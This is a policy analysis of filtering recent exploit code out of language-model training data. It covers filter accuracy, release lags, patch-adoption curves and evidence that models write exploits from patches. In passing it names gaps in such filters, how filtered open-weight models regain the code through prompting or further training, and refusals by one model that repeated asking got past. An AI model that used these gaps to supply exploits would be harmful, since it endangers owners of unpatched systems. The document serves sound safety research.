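In an invented batch of 1,000 security documents, 40 contain exploit code for widely unpatched flaws. Step 1 selects 38 of the 40, step 2 recognizes exploit code in 34 of those, and step 3 links 27 of the 34 to the right vulnerability. The filter also withholds nine documents by mistake: five fakes, three programs that only check for a flaw, and one old exploit with a mistyped identifier.

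- Precision = 27 / (27 + 9) = 75%
- Recall = 27 / 40 = 67.5%

Seven of the 13 misses happen at the linking step. If the developer adds a comparison with known exploits and it links 32 of the 34 documents instead of 27, recall rises to 80% and precision to 32/41, or 78%. In this example, a perfect classifier at step 1 could add at most two documents.

*RedSage* reports 93.8% precision and 90.2% recall for its classifier, but these figures come from validation texts and measure only how well it identifies texts about cybersecurity. Together with the reported accuracy of 97.3%, they imply that about 17% of the validation texts were about security and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the rest. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 300 million web documents, more than twice as many as it actually flagged in total. The rate of wrong flags must therefore be lower on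 ordinary web pages, but the validation results don't show how much lower. A developer would have to check samples of both the withheld and the kept documents by hand.

### Hard cases

Copies are the most common difficulty. About 85% of the 87,832 repositories in Robin The's study are forks, which are copies of other users' GitHub repositories. Web crawls also contain duplicates. *RedSage* used a collection that had been deduplicated only within each crawl. After some general text was mixed in, removing near-duplicates across all the crawls cut the number of documents by 58.4%. The developer should group copies before step 3 and make one decision for each group. Otherwise, the filter may withhold the original and keep a copy.

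Grouping also helps with wrong labels, since some people rename a fork after a different CVE and leave the code unchanged. Robin The examined 70 forks with altered identifiers and found that 24 of the new identifiers were invalid or unrelated to the code. The filter should trust the identifier on the original over the one on the copy. It also has to recognize irregular spellings, such as identifiers with spaces, long dashes or no punctuation.

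Translating an article usually leaves its code unchanged, so a filter could still find an exploit in a translated article if it checks for code in text of that language. *CyberSecurity-100B* doesn't run its code detector on Chinese text, so it marks every Chinese document as having no code. A filter built this way would let any exploit with a Chinese explanation into the training data.

Some documents cover many vulnerabilities. In Robin The's data, 11,091 repositories, or about 13%, name more than one CVE. Removing a whole document whenever one of its flaws is inside its withholding window would keep large collections out of the training data nearly all the time. If a collection covers 50 flaws and each independently has a 5% chance of being inside its window, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one is. Masking only the affected exploits avoids this, provided the filter can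 detect where each one begins and ends.

Other code works on a whole family of flaws. Dang and colleagues note that exploits for some common types of flaw follow such regular patterns that researchers could turn them into general templates. The rule can't be applied to a template, because a template has no patch date or unpatched share. Keeping it fits the decision to leave general techniques in the training data, unless the document also names a specific target that is still widely unpatched. But this leaves a gap, because a model that has learned the template may need only the target's details to attack a new flaw of the same type.

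Dates cause trouble mainly when the code has no vulnerability identifier. If it has one, the rule uses the date of the patch, regardless of when the page appeared. Otherwise the developer needs the page's age, but training collections often record only when a crawler visited, so a ten-year-old page that a crawler found last month looks new. The records in *CyberSecurity-100B* have no field for a publication date or a CVE identifier, though the web address sometimes helps. A page must be at least as old as the earliest crawl that contains it.

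An exploit can also be published before its flaw gets a CVE. Dang and colleagues describe a report from February 2022 whose CVE came out three months later and was never added to the report. *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021) describes a serious flaw that got its CVE almost a year after the exploit appeared on Exploit-DB, and another exploit that still had no CVE after seven months. The developer should therefore run step 3 again on unlinked code before each snapshot.

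### Would a fixed age work just as well?

A simpler rule would drop all exploit code younger than a fixed age, such as one year, whether or not the vulnerability has been patched. The developer could measure the age of the page or of the vulnerability, and these give very different results.

If the withholding period starts on the page's date, the developer doesn't have to link the code to a vulnerability. But people keep publishing exploit code for old flaws. Among the repositories in Robin The's study that name a single CVE, about 44% appeared more than 100 days after the CVE's publication and 24% more than a year after. Many of these later repositories are forks of older code. The study left out repositories created more than three years after the CVE's publication. A rule based on page dates would withhold this code even if nearly everyone had installed the patch, and it would rely on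 dates that web crawls often lack.

Counting from the vulnerability's publication date avoids both problems, but it again requires the developer to link the code to a CVE. The developer only avoids having to look up the share of systems that are still unpatched, which is useful because that share is hard to measure for many products.

A short fixed age limit, such as 99 days, would let in exploit code for slowly patched products too soon. A one-year limit would cover most of those products, because only 9% of all cases in Qualys' latest data were still open after a year. At the 2025 rate, a one-year limit would withhold about 14,400 exploits at a time instead of 3,900, not counting copies, but either number is tiny compared with the billions of documents in a training set.

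The one-year rule is therefore the better starting point, unless the extra nine months of exploit code prove valuable to legitimate users. Under that rule, the developer could measure the unpatched share only for the exceptions, which are products still widely unpatched after a year and flaws that nearly everyone fixed within weeks.

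## What does the window still protect once the model is in use?

For most products, the window protects very little once the model is in use. A developer decides what to withhold on the day of the training snapshot, but outsiders first use the model months later and may keep using it for a year or more. If the release lag is six months, the threshold is 0.2 and owners patch as the latest Qualys curve describes, then by release day they will have patched at least 86% of the systems affected by any flaw on the withheld list. Network equipment is the main exception, because its owners patch slowly.

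### From snapshot to release

The release lag, L, is the time from the snapshot to the model's release. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff instead of a snapshot date. The cutoff, the date after which a model knows little or nothing about the world, is the closest public substitute.

OpenAI's model pages *GPT-5*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-6 Astra* give exact cutoff dates. The cutoff for GPT-5.1 comes from Koog's *GPT5_1*, the documentation of a third-party programming library. The release dates for all four OpenAI models come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* give only the month of the cutoff. The release date below for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and may be off by a few days.

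| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | L in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 311 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 30, 2024 | November 12, 2025 | 408 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 31, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 102 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 129 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 155 |
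| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 126 |

Where the developer gives only a month for the cutoff, L counts from the last day of that month, so the true lag could be up to 30 days longer. The median L is 129 days. The four 2026 models came out two to five months after their cutoffs, a much shorter lag than for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

A new model can use an old snapshot. GPT-5.1 has the same cutoff as GPT-5, which is why its lag is the longest in the table. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the older model's card for the training data. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all have data up to January 2026. A developer that reuses a snapshot also reuses the old list of withheld exploits, unless it runs the filter again.

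### Why the data can be older than the cutoff

For some models, Anthropic publishes both the date the training data end and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data run to July 2025, but the reliable cutoff is February 2025. Haiku 4.5 probably came out on October 15, 2025, a year before its earliest possible retirement date, so its release lagged the end of the training data by 76 days and the reliable cutoff by 229.

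One likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a snapshot holds fewer pages about its last few months than a later snapshot would hold about the same months. In the GitHub data, exploit code also often arrived months late, so the filter would find disproportionately little code for the newest flaws.

The gap between a model's training data and its release is wider when newer data was added only in later training. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* includes the same warning. Google probably pretrained the family on data up to January 2025 and added newer material in later stages. The release lag of Gemini 3.8 Flash is 155 days counted from March 2026,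 but 579 days counted from January 2025.

A developer that trains in stages has to filter each batch of data, and the code to withhold may differ between batches. With a 99-day window, a filter run on January 31, 2025 would have withheld exploit code for flaws patched since late October 2024. Those windows had all closed long before March 2026, so the newer batch could have included that code. If the developer filtered only the pretraining data, the newer batch would also include exploit code for flaws from early 2026, which the rule is meant to exclude.

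The main example below uses L = 182 days, which is somewhat longer than the stated cutoffs of 2026 models imply and much shorter than Google's older date implies. Qualys also published a figure for day 182.

### How long models stay in use

A model's service life, D, is the time from its release to its retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models retired in 2026. They were available for 365 to 774 days, with a median of 412, counting from the dates in their model IDs, which can differ from the release dates by a few weeks. Anthropic also says it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

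OpenAI's models tend to last longer. The table adds OpenAI's shutdown dates and Google Cloud's earliest possible retirement date for one Gemini model.

| Model | Available from | Available until | D in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 (date in ID) | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 (date in ID) | November 30, 2026 | 427 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | October 16, 2026 or later | At least 486 |
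| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 505 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 640 |

These dates apply to the programming interfaces that businesses use. GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app on March 11, 2026, four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but software companies can keep building on it for another year. A model can also remain available after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, whose training data stop at August 2023, in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers and to developers who ask.

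The calculations below use a service life of D = 364 days, which is near the short end. A longer service life would mostly add time on the flat part of the patch-adoption curve.

### How many systems are still vulnerable by then?

Let a be the age of a patch, in days, when the developer takes the snapshot. When the model has been out for t days, the patch is a + L + t days old, so the unpatched share is

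S(a + L + t), for t from 0 to D.

S doesn't rise with age, so its highest value while the model is in use is S(a + L), on release day. The average over the whole service life is

(1/D) × ∫₀ᴰ S(a + L + t) dt.

React2Shell illustrates this with real dates. In this hypothetical example, Anthropic applied the rule, with θ = 0.2, to a snapshot taken on January 31, 2026, and used it for Claude Fable 5. The shares below come from the pooled Qualys curve, not from counts of React servers.

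| Date | Event | Days since the patch | Unpatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2026 | Snapshot; the filter withholds the exploit code | 59 | 28% |
| June 9, 2026 | Release of Fable 5 | 188 | 13% |
| June 9, 2027 | Earliest retirement of Fable 5 | 553 | 9% or less |

When the training data snapshot is taken, the exploit code is still well within its withholding window. But nobody outside Anthropic can use the model until June, and by then the share of systems still unpatched is below the threshold, so the rule no longer gives any reason to withhold the code.

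The same thing happens to everything on the list when L, the time from snapshot to release, is 182 days. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter withholds exploit code for flaws patched in the 99 days before the snapshot. On release day, those patches are between 182 and 281 days old, and the unpatched share is 13.4% for the newest flaws and 9.7% for the oldest. Over a year of use, the share averages between 9.1% and 9.8%, if the curve stays level at 9% after the first year.

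| Threshold θ | Age limit for withholding code at the snapshot | Age limit for flaws still above θ at release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 days | None qualify |
| 0.1 | 272 days | 90 days |
| 0.05 | No limit within the year observed | No limit within the year observed |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter withholds exploit code for flaws up to nine months old at the snapshot. When the model is released, only flaws that were up to three months old at the snapshot still meet the condition for withholding.

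A window of W days can still be open at release only if L, the lag between the training data snapshot and release, is shorter than W. Claude Fable 5.1 would meet this condition at a threshold of 0.2, since its lag was 63 days. Code for flaws patched in the last 36 days before the snapshot would still be inside its window on release day. The last of those windows would close 36 days later, so even with an unusually short lag, the rule's condition for withholding code would hold for only about a tenth of the model's first year.

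The filter still has some use below the threshold, since Qualys counted 70.9 million cases still open at day 182 in its latest cycle. But if those machines justify withholding code from a model released today, the threshold should have been set lower than 0.2.

### Looking ahead to the release date

One correction is for the developer to test whether S(a + L) will be above θ at release, rather than whether S(a) is above θ at the snapshot. Release day is the right day to choose because the unpatched share is highest then and only falls afterwards.

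At the same threshold, the forward-looking rule always withholds less than the original rule because it shortens every window by L days. At 0.2, it withholds nothing on the pooled curve. At 0.1, it withholds code for flaws up to 90 days old, almost the same list as the original rule at 0.2. A developer who adopts the original rule at 0.2 is in effect choosing to protect systems when about a tenth of them remain unpatched. That may be sensible, but it differs from withholding code that works on "most" systems.

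The forward-looking rule is also much more sensitive to errors. On the pooled curve with L = 182, a threshold above 13.4% withholds nothing and one below 9% withholds everything from the past year, so the useful settings span only about four and a half percentage points. Qualys' two curves for 2025 differ by almost nine points around day 90, so no one can place a threshold reliably inside that range. The developer also has to guess L, and a delay of two months after the snapshot would change the list.

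This is another argument for the simple one-year age limit. The limit doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve, and it withholds the same code even if the release date is wrong.

### Which unpatched systems would the rule cover?

The filter can affect only flaws whose exploit code was available at the snapshot, and only those young enough for the rule to withhold. A rough calculation shows how large that group is on release day. It rests on five assumptions:

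- Makers patch the same number of vulnerabilities every day, and each affects the same number of systems, N.
- Owners patch all of them according to the 2024–25 Qualys curve, with straight lines between the published points. Day 0 has 85.8% of cases open.
- The day CISA listed a flaw, which is Qualys' day 0, stands in for the day of the patch.
- Exploit code for every flaw is public by the snapshot, and the filter finds all of it.
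- L is 182 days and θ is 0.2.

If makers patch one flaw a day, the number of open cases on release day is N times the area under the curve. The area for the first 364 days is 68.4. Of this, 49.2 comes from flaws patched after the snapshot, 11.4 from flaws on the withheld list, and 7.8 from flaws whose exploit code stayed in the training data.

| Age of patch on release day | What happened to the exploit code | Share of first-year cases | Share with four older years added |
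|---|---|---|---|
| Under 182 days | Didn't exist at the snapshot | 72.0% | 24.7% |
| 182–281 days | Withheld | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Over 281 days | Left in the data | 11.4% | 69.6% |

The last column also includes the flaws of the four previous years, on the assumption that 9% of systems remain unpatched for each. They add 131 to the total, nearly twice as much as the whole first year, because a small share of systems stays unpatched for so long. With these flaws included, the rule covers about 6% of open cases.

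The 9% is the weakest assumption, because Qualys followed none of the flaws in these figures for more than a year after listing. The true share probably keeps falling as owners replace old machines. If the older flaws averaged 4.5%, the rule would still cover less than a tenth of open cases (8.5%).

The assumption that the same number of flaws is disclosed each day is also unrealistic for 2026, when the monthly count roughly doubled between January and August. If the number of newly patched flaws had doubled every six and a half months throughout the year before release, about 84% of first-year cases would involve flaws newer than the snapshot and about 11% would involve withheld code.

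The release lag makes less difference than one might expect.

| L in days | Model with this lag | Unpatched share for withheld flaws at release | Rule's share of first-year cases | Rule's share over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15–27% | 28% | 10% |
| 126 | GPT-6 Astra | 12–18% | 21% | 7% |
| 182 | None (main example) | 10–13% | 17% | 6% |
| 311 | GPT-5 | 9% | 7% | 5% |

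Cutting the lag from ten months to two roughly doubles the share of cases the rule covers over five years, but only to a tenth. (For GPT-5, the first-year figure is low partly because many of the withheld flaws are more than a year old by release day.) The one-year age limit with L = 182 covers more: 28% of first-year cases, which is all those that existed at the snapshot, and 18% of cases over five years.

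The window covers a smaller share of open cases as the model stays in use. A year after release in the main example, the withheld share over five years has fallen from 5.7% to 4.4%, while the share from flaws newer than the snapshot has risen from 24.7% to 42.5%. Filtering the training data cannot affect those newer flaws. A model can also exploit flaws that appear after its training cutoff. In OpenAI's tests for its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model exploited vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, after its April cutoff, far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

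These figures count vulnerable machines, not attacks. An attacker may care more about one neglected firewall than a hundred laptops, so the rule could prevent more or less than 6% of the harm.

### Products that owners patch slowly

Network equipment takes longer to patch. Qualys found that half of the fixes to Cisco IOS XE, the router system, took more than 232 days. The median was almost the same, 231 days, for a flaw in products from F5, another network equipment maker. Qualys didn't publish full curves for either, so the pace of patching before the median is a guess.

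For Cisco, the unpatched share probably follows a path between two simple curves. In the first, it halves every 232 days. In the second, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero on day 464. The average time to close would be 335 days under the first curve and 232 under the second, and Qualys' actual average of 263 lies between them. Both curves may be too optimistic, because those figures leave out unfixed machines.

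| Cisco IOS XE, with L = 182 and θ = 0.2 | Halving every 232 days | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the window | 539 days | 371 days |
| Unpatched share at release, for a flaw patched on the snapshot date | 58% | 61% |
| Time after release before that flaw's window closes | 357 days | 189 days |
| Rule's share of all open cases at release | 47% | 37% |

The rule works as its supporters intend for this kind of product. More than half of the affected routers are still vulnerable when the model is released, and the window stays open for at least six months of the model's service life. Looking ahead to release makes little difference here, because a flaw patched shortly before the snapshot qualifies under the rule either way.

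Network equipment is a small part of all the systems in Qualys' records, but attackers can often reach it directly from the internet. A developer could get most of the benefit by focusing the filter on such products, because enough of them are still unpatched on the model's release day that filtering would help even if the data had large errors. Laptop owners usually patch within two weeks, so the filter would stop mattering for laptops before the developer finished training.

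### Code that stays out too long

The filter can also have the opposite problem of keeping code from users long after its window has closed. In the main example, with L = 182 and D = 364, the model retires 546 days after the snapshot, but the windows for withheld code all close within 99 days of it. Each piece of code therefore stays missing for 447 to 546 days after its window closes, including the model's entire time in use. A security tester working on a network full of old machines would lack exactly the exploits that the rule would now allow in the training data.

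Withheld exploit code reaches users through a later model. If the developer takes a snapshot of the training data every P days, the code enters a snapshot up to P days after its window closes, and the new model comes out another L days later. Users therefore get the code between L and L + P days after the window closes. Anthropic's stated cutoffs moved from August 2025 to January 2026 and then to May 2026, so P was four or five months. If L is about four months, users would get the code four to nine months after the window closes.

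Claude Opus 5, for example, has a May 2026 training cutoff. By the end of that month, the React patch was 179 days old and the unpatched share on the pooled curve was below 14%, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would have let the React2Shell exploit code back into the training data. Opus 5 probably came out on July 24, 2026, a year before the earliest retirement date Anthropic lists for it. Anthropic would have released Fable 5 without the code in June and Opus 5 with it 45 days later.

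An attacker who wanted a model to recall the exploit code would then switch to Opus 5. Any protection from the gap in Fable 5 would have lasted about six weeks, while customers who had built products on Fable 5 would lack the code until at least June 2027. The protection is useful only until some developer releases a capable model that has the code, regardless of how long the filtered model stays in service.

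Developers could shorten the delay for hosted models by updating them between trainings, but they couldn't update every copy of an open-weight model. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has pretraining data up to January 2025, according to NVIDIA, which distributes a version of it. If Google had applied a 99-day window, code for a flaw patched on January 31, 2025 would have become eligible for training again on May 10, 2025. Copies of the model in use in December 2026, almost 19 months later, would still lack that code, and would lack it for as long as anyone ran them.

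D has no upper limit for such copies, so the average share of machines left unpatched over a copy's lifetime falls towards the share that owners never patch. Eventually, withholding the code helps protect only those machines. Anyone with a copy, including an attacker, can also supply the missing code in a prompt or train the copy on it.

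## How much less can a model do without the exploit code?

A strong model can probably do almost as much without the exploit code. Filtering can stop a model from recalling a particular exploit, but an attacker can still find the code online, and the best models can write a new exploit from the patch within hours. Filtering could matter more for weaker open-weight models that people use without web access. No one appears to have trained the same model with and without recent exploit code, so the evidence comes from filtering other subjects out of training data and from testing models on flaws newer than their training data.

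### Filtering experiments on weapons knowledge

The most thorough public test of a training filter is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Their filter first searches each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

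The researchers filtered the main pretraining data with only the keyword search, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They tried the classifier on a smaller collection used at the end of training, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The researchers tested the models on public questions about harmless biology related to bioweapons. When the models couldn't compare the answer options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though less than a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text did. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

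The filter's main advantage was durability. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. The models still resisted learning the material, whereas other defenses usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers concede that their test didn't involve much training in absolute terms, but they argue that an attacker would struggle to obtain good text to train on. Building the biology collection they used, along with similar collections and tests, had cost more than $200,000. That argument doesn't apply to exploit code, because anyone can download tens of thousands of exploits for free.

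Filtering was ineffective when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The post-training method resisted this, but no defense resisted further training combined with supplied text.

Anthropic's experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), had a smaller effect. It compared pairs of models trained on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment is weak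 evidence of how well filtering would work for a model that would otherwise know the subject thoroughly.

Chen and colleagues also tried several classifiers. The one that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents that a classifier needing less compute had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. A developer who filters exploit code should therefore test the trained model as well as the classifier.

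### Why exploit code may behave differently

One sample question in the biology test is about which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. A model can't work that out by reasoning, and checking a guess would take a laboratory. An exploit is much easier to reconstruct. An attacker can install the vulnerable software and let the model try repeatedly, seeing within minutes whether each attempt worked. The patch also shows which lines of the program were wrong.

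*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. An exploit for a particular flaw is precise knowledge of this kind. The ability to write exploits is a broader skill that draws on programming, debugging and an understanding of how software fails, all of which a model learns from a very large number of documents. Removing a few thousand recent exploits should therefore affect a model's knowledge of those exploits much more than its ability to write new ones.

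### Three routes to a working exploit

Someone with a language model can get a working exploit for a known vulnerability in three ways:

1. Recall: the model reproduces exploit code that it learned in training.
2. Search: the user or the model finds the code online.
3. Writing: the model creates an exploit from the advisory, the patch or the software itself.

The filter blocks only recall. Let r, s and w be the chances that recall, search and writing would each succeed for a given flaw. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)(1 − w). Filtering sets r to zero, which lowers the chance of success by

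r × (1 − s) × (1 − w).

The filter is therefore useful only when the model would otherwise have reproduced the exploit from its training data and both other routes would have failed. The table uses invented values.

| Situation | r | s | w | Success with the code in training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with web access | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 92% | 90% |
| Strong model without web access | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 50% |
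| Weak model without web access | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 7% | 2% |

The weak model loses about 70% of its successes, but it had few to begin with. The formula probably overstates the filter's effect in all three cases, because it treats the routes as independent when they aren't. For example, a simple exploit for a famous flaw is easier to remember, find and write.

### How much do models rely on recall?

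The best evidence on how much models rely on recall comes from comparing their performance on flaws disclosed before and after their training cutoff. If models mostly repeat exploits they have read, they should do much worse on the later flaws.

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 100 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers. The flaws came from a Google program that pays researchers to demonstrate working exploits. For each flaw, the team gave an AI agent the patch and a virtual machine running the vulnerable version, but no internet access. The agent had to produce a proof of concept that crashed the machine, an early step towards a full exploit.

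| OpenAI model | Patched before the cutoff | Patched after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning setting | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the groups are so small that a real effect could easily go undetected. For the stronger model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points worse on the older flaws to 26 points better, by a standard approximation. If the six-point difference is real and comes from recall, the formula above gives an r of about 0.13. That may be too high for exploit code alone, because the model could also have read advisories and discussions of the older flaws.

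The split by date could hide some recall. Pu and colleagues sorted the flaws by patch date, but Google's program publishes exploits only after a grace period. Some flaws in the "before" group may therefore have had no public exploit by the cutoff.

The agent's behavior suggests that it was mostly solving the problem rather than recalling an answer. The stronger model made 7.4 attempts per flaw on average, and only six of its 56 successes came on the first attempt. Three of those six were for flaws patched after the cutoff. It also succeeded on only 29% of flaws that depend on the precise timing of events, against 64% of the others, as one would expect if difficulty mattered more than memory.

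*SEC-bench* (2025) includes a smaller comparison of 15 flaws from before the cutoff and 15 from after it. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3 Haiku did consistently better on the older flaws. In patching, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher on the newer flaws and Haiku scored 6.7 points lower, but each difference is a single flaw out of 15.

### Finding the exploit online

A model with web access can look up the exploit code that the filter removes. The *Deep Ignorance* result with supplied abstracts suggests that a filtered model can use such text well, at least for answering questions. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agents that broke into practice websites did far worse without reference documents or detailed instructions.

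*Deep Ignorance* also notes that when a model can search for dangerous information, a person usually could too, so the model adds little. This is especially true of exploits, because someone who has found a complete, working exploit can often run it without a model. A model is more useful when the published code is broken or needs changes to work against a different version of the software. But the user then already has the code and can paste it into the prompt, so the training filter makes no difference.

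### Writing an exploit from the patch

Early models could write exploits only with a lot of help, if at all. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a GPT-4 agent, given the CVE description of each flaw, exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 and the open models of the time exploited none. The 87% therefore measures how well the GPT-4 agent could use a public advisory.

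Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They tested Anthropic's models on 18 patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, with safeguards turned off and no internet access. All the Windows flaws came after every model's training cutoff, so the models could not have recalled them. Each model had three tries at each step. The best model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, partly because of its skill at writing exploits (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

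| Model | Firefox: crash (of 18) | Firefox: working exploit | Windows: crash (of 21) | Windows: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No figure | 1 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, including failed attempts, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser because it used only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages.

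These tests don't show how much an advisory helps, because the models' access to source code also differed. In the Windows test, they had Microsoft's advisory but not the Windows source code, while in the Firefox test they had the source code but not Mozilla's advisory. Pu and colleagues offer a rough indication from the notes programmers attach to their patches. Their stronger model succeeded on 6 of 13 flaws when the note didn't mention a problem that someone could trigger, on 44 of 79 when it did, and on 6 of 8 when it also explained how to trigger it. More detail seems to help, but the model often succeeded with little more than the changed code.

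Two other experiments used flaws that were new to the models. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and set them exploit-writing tasks with different protections in place. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*, GPT-5.2 completed every task and Opus 4.5 completed all but two. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit Firefox flaws that the model had found itself. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Memory of published exploits is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Opus 4.6 had discovered the flaws.

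Open-weight models can now do this too. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The two-point gap could easily be due to chance. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

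These rates are probably already out of date for the strongest models, given GPT-6 Astra's results on flaws from after its cutoff.

Attackers don't yet seem to be using this ability on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing has been between two and five days every year since 2022. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days in 2020–2025. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new models, or they may be using them in ways that don't show up in CISA's catalog. If most attackers still depend on ready-made code, preventing models from recalling it is more useful today than the laboratory results suggest, though attackers can still search for it.

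### The best case for the filter

The filter is most useful when an unskilled person's only help is a weak model. The model can't write an exploit on its own, and the person may not know which exploit to look for or how to adapt it. An open-weight model's refusals offer little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusals. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, allowed it to help develop exploits.

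How long this case lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models learn to write exploits themselves. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. One network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table compares AISI's results with two later estimates.

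| Estimate by | Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | Several | About 8 |

AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Even with an eight-month gap, an open-weight model would catch up with today's best closed models before many of the models now in use were retired.

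A model that lags by a few months can still be too large to run at home. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would rent a server or pay a company to run it, which is cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's models.

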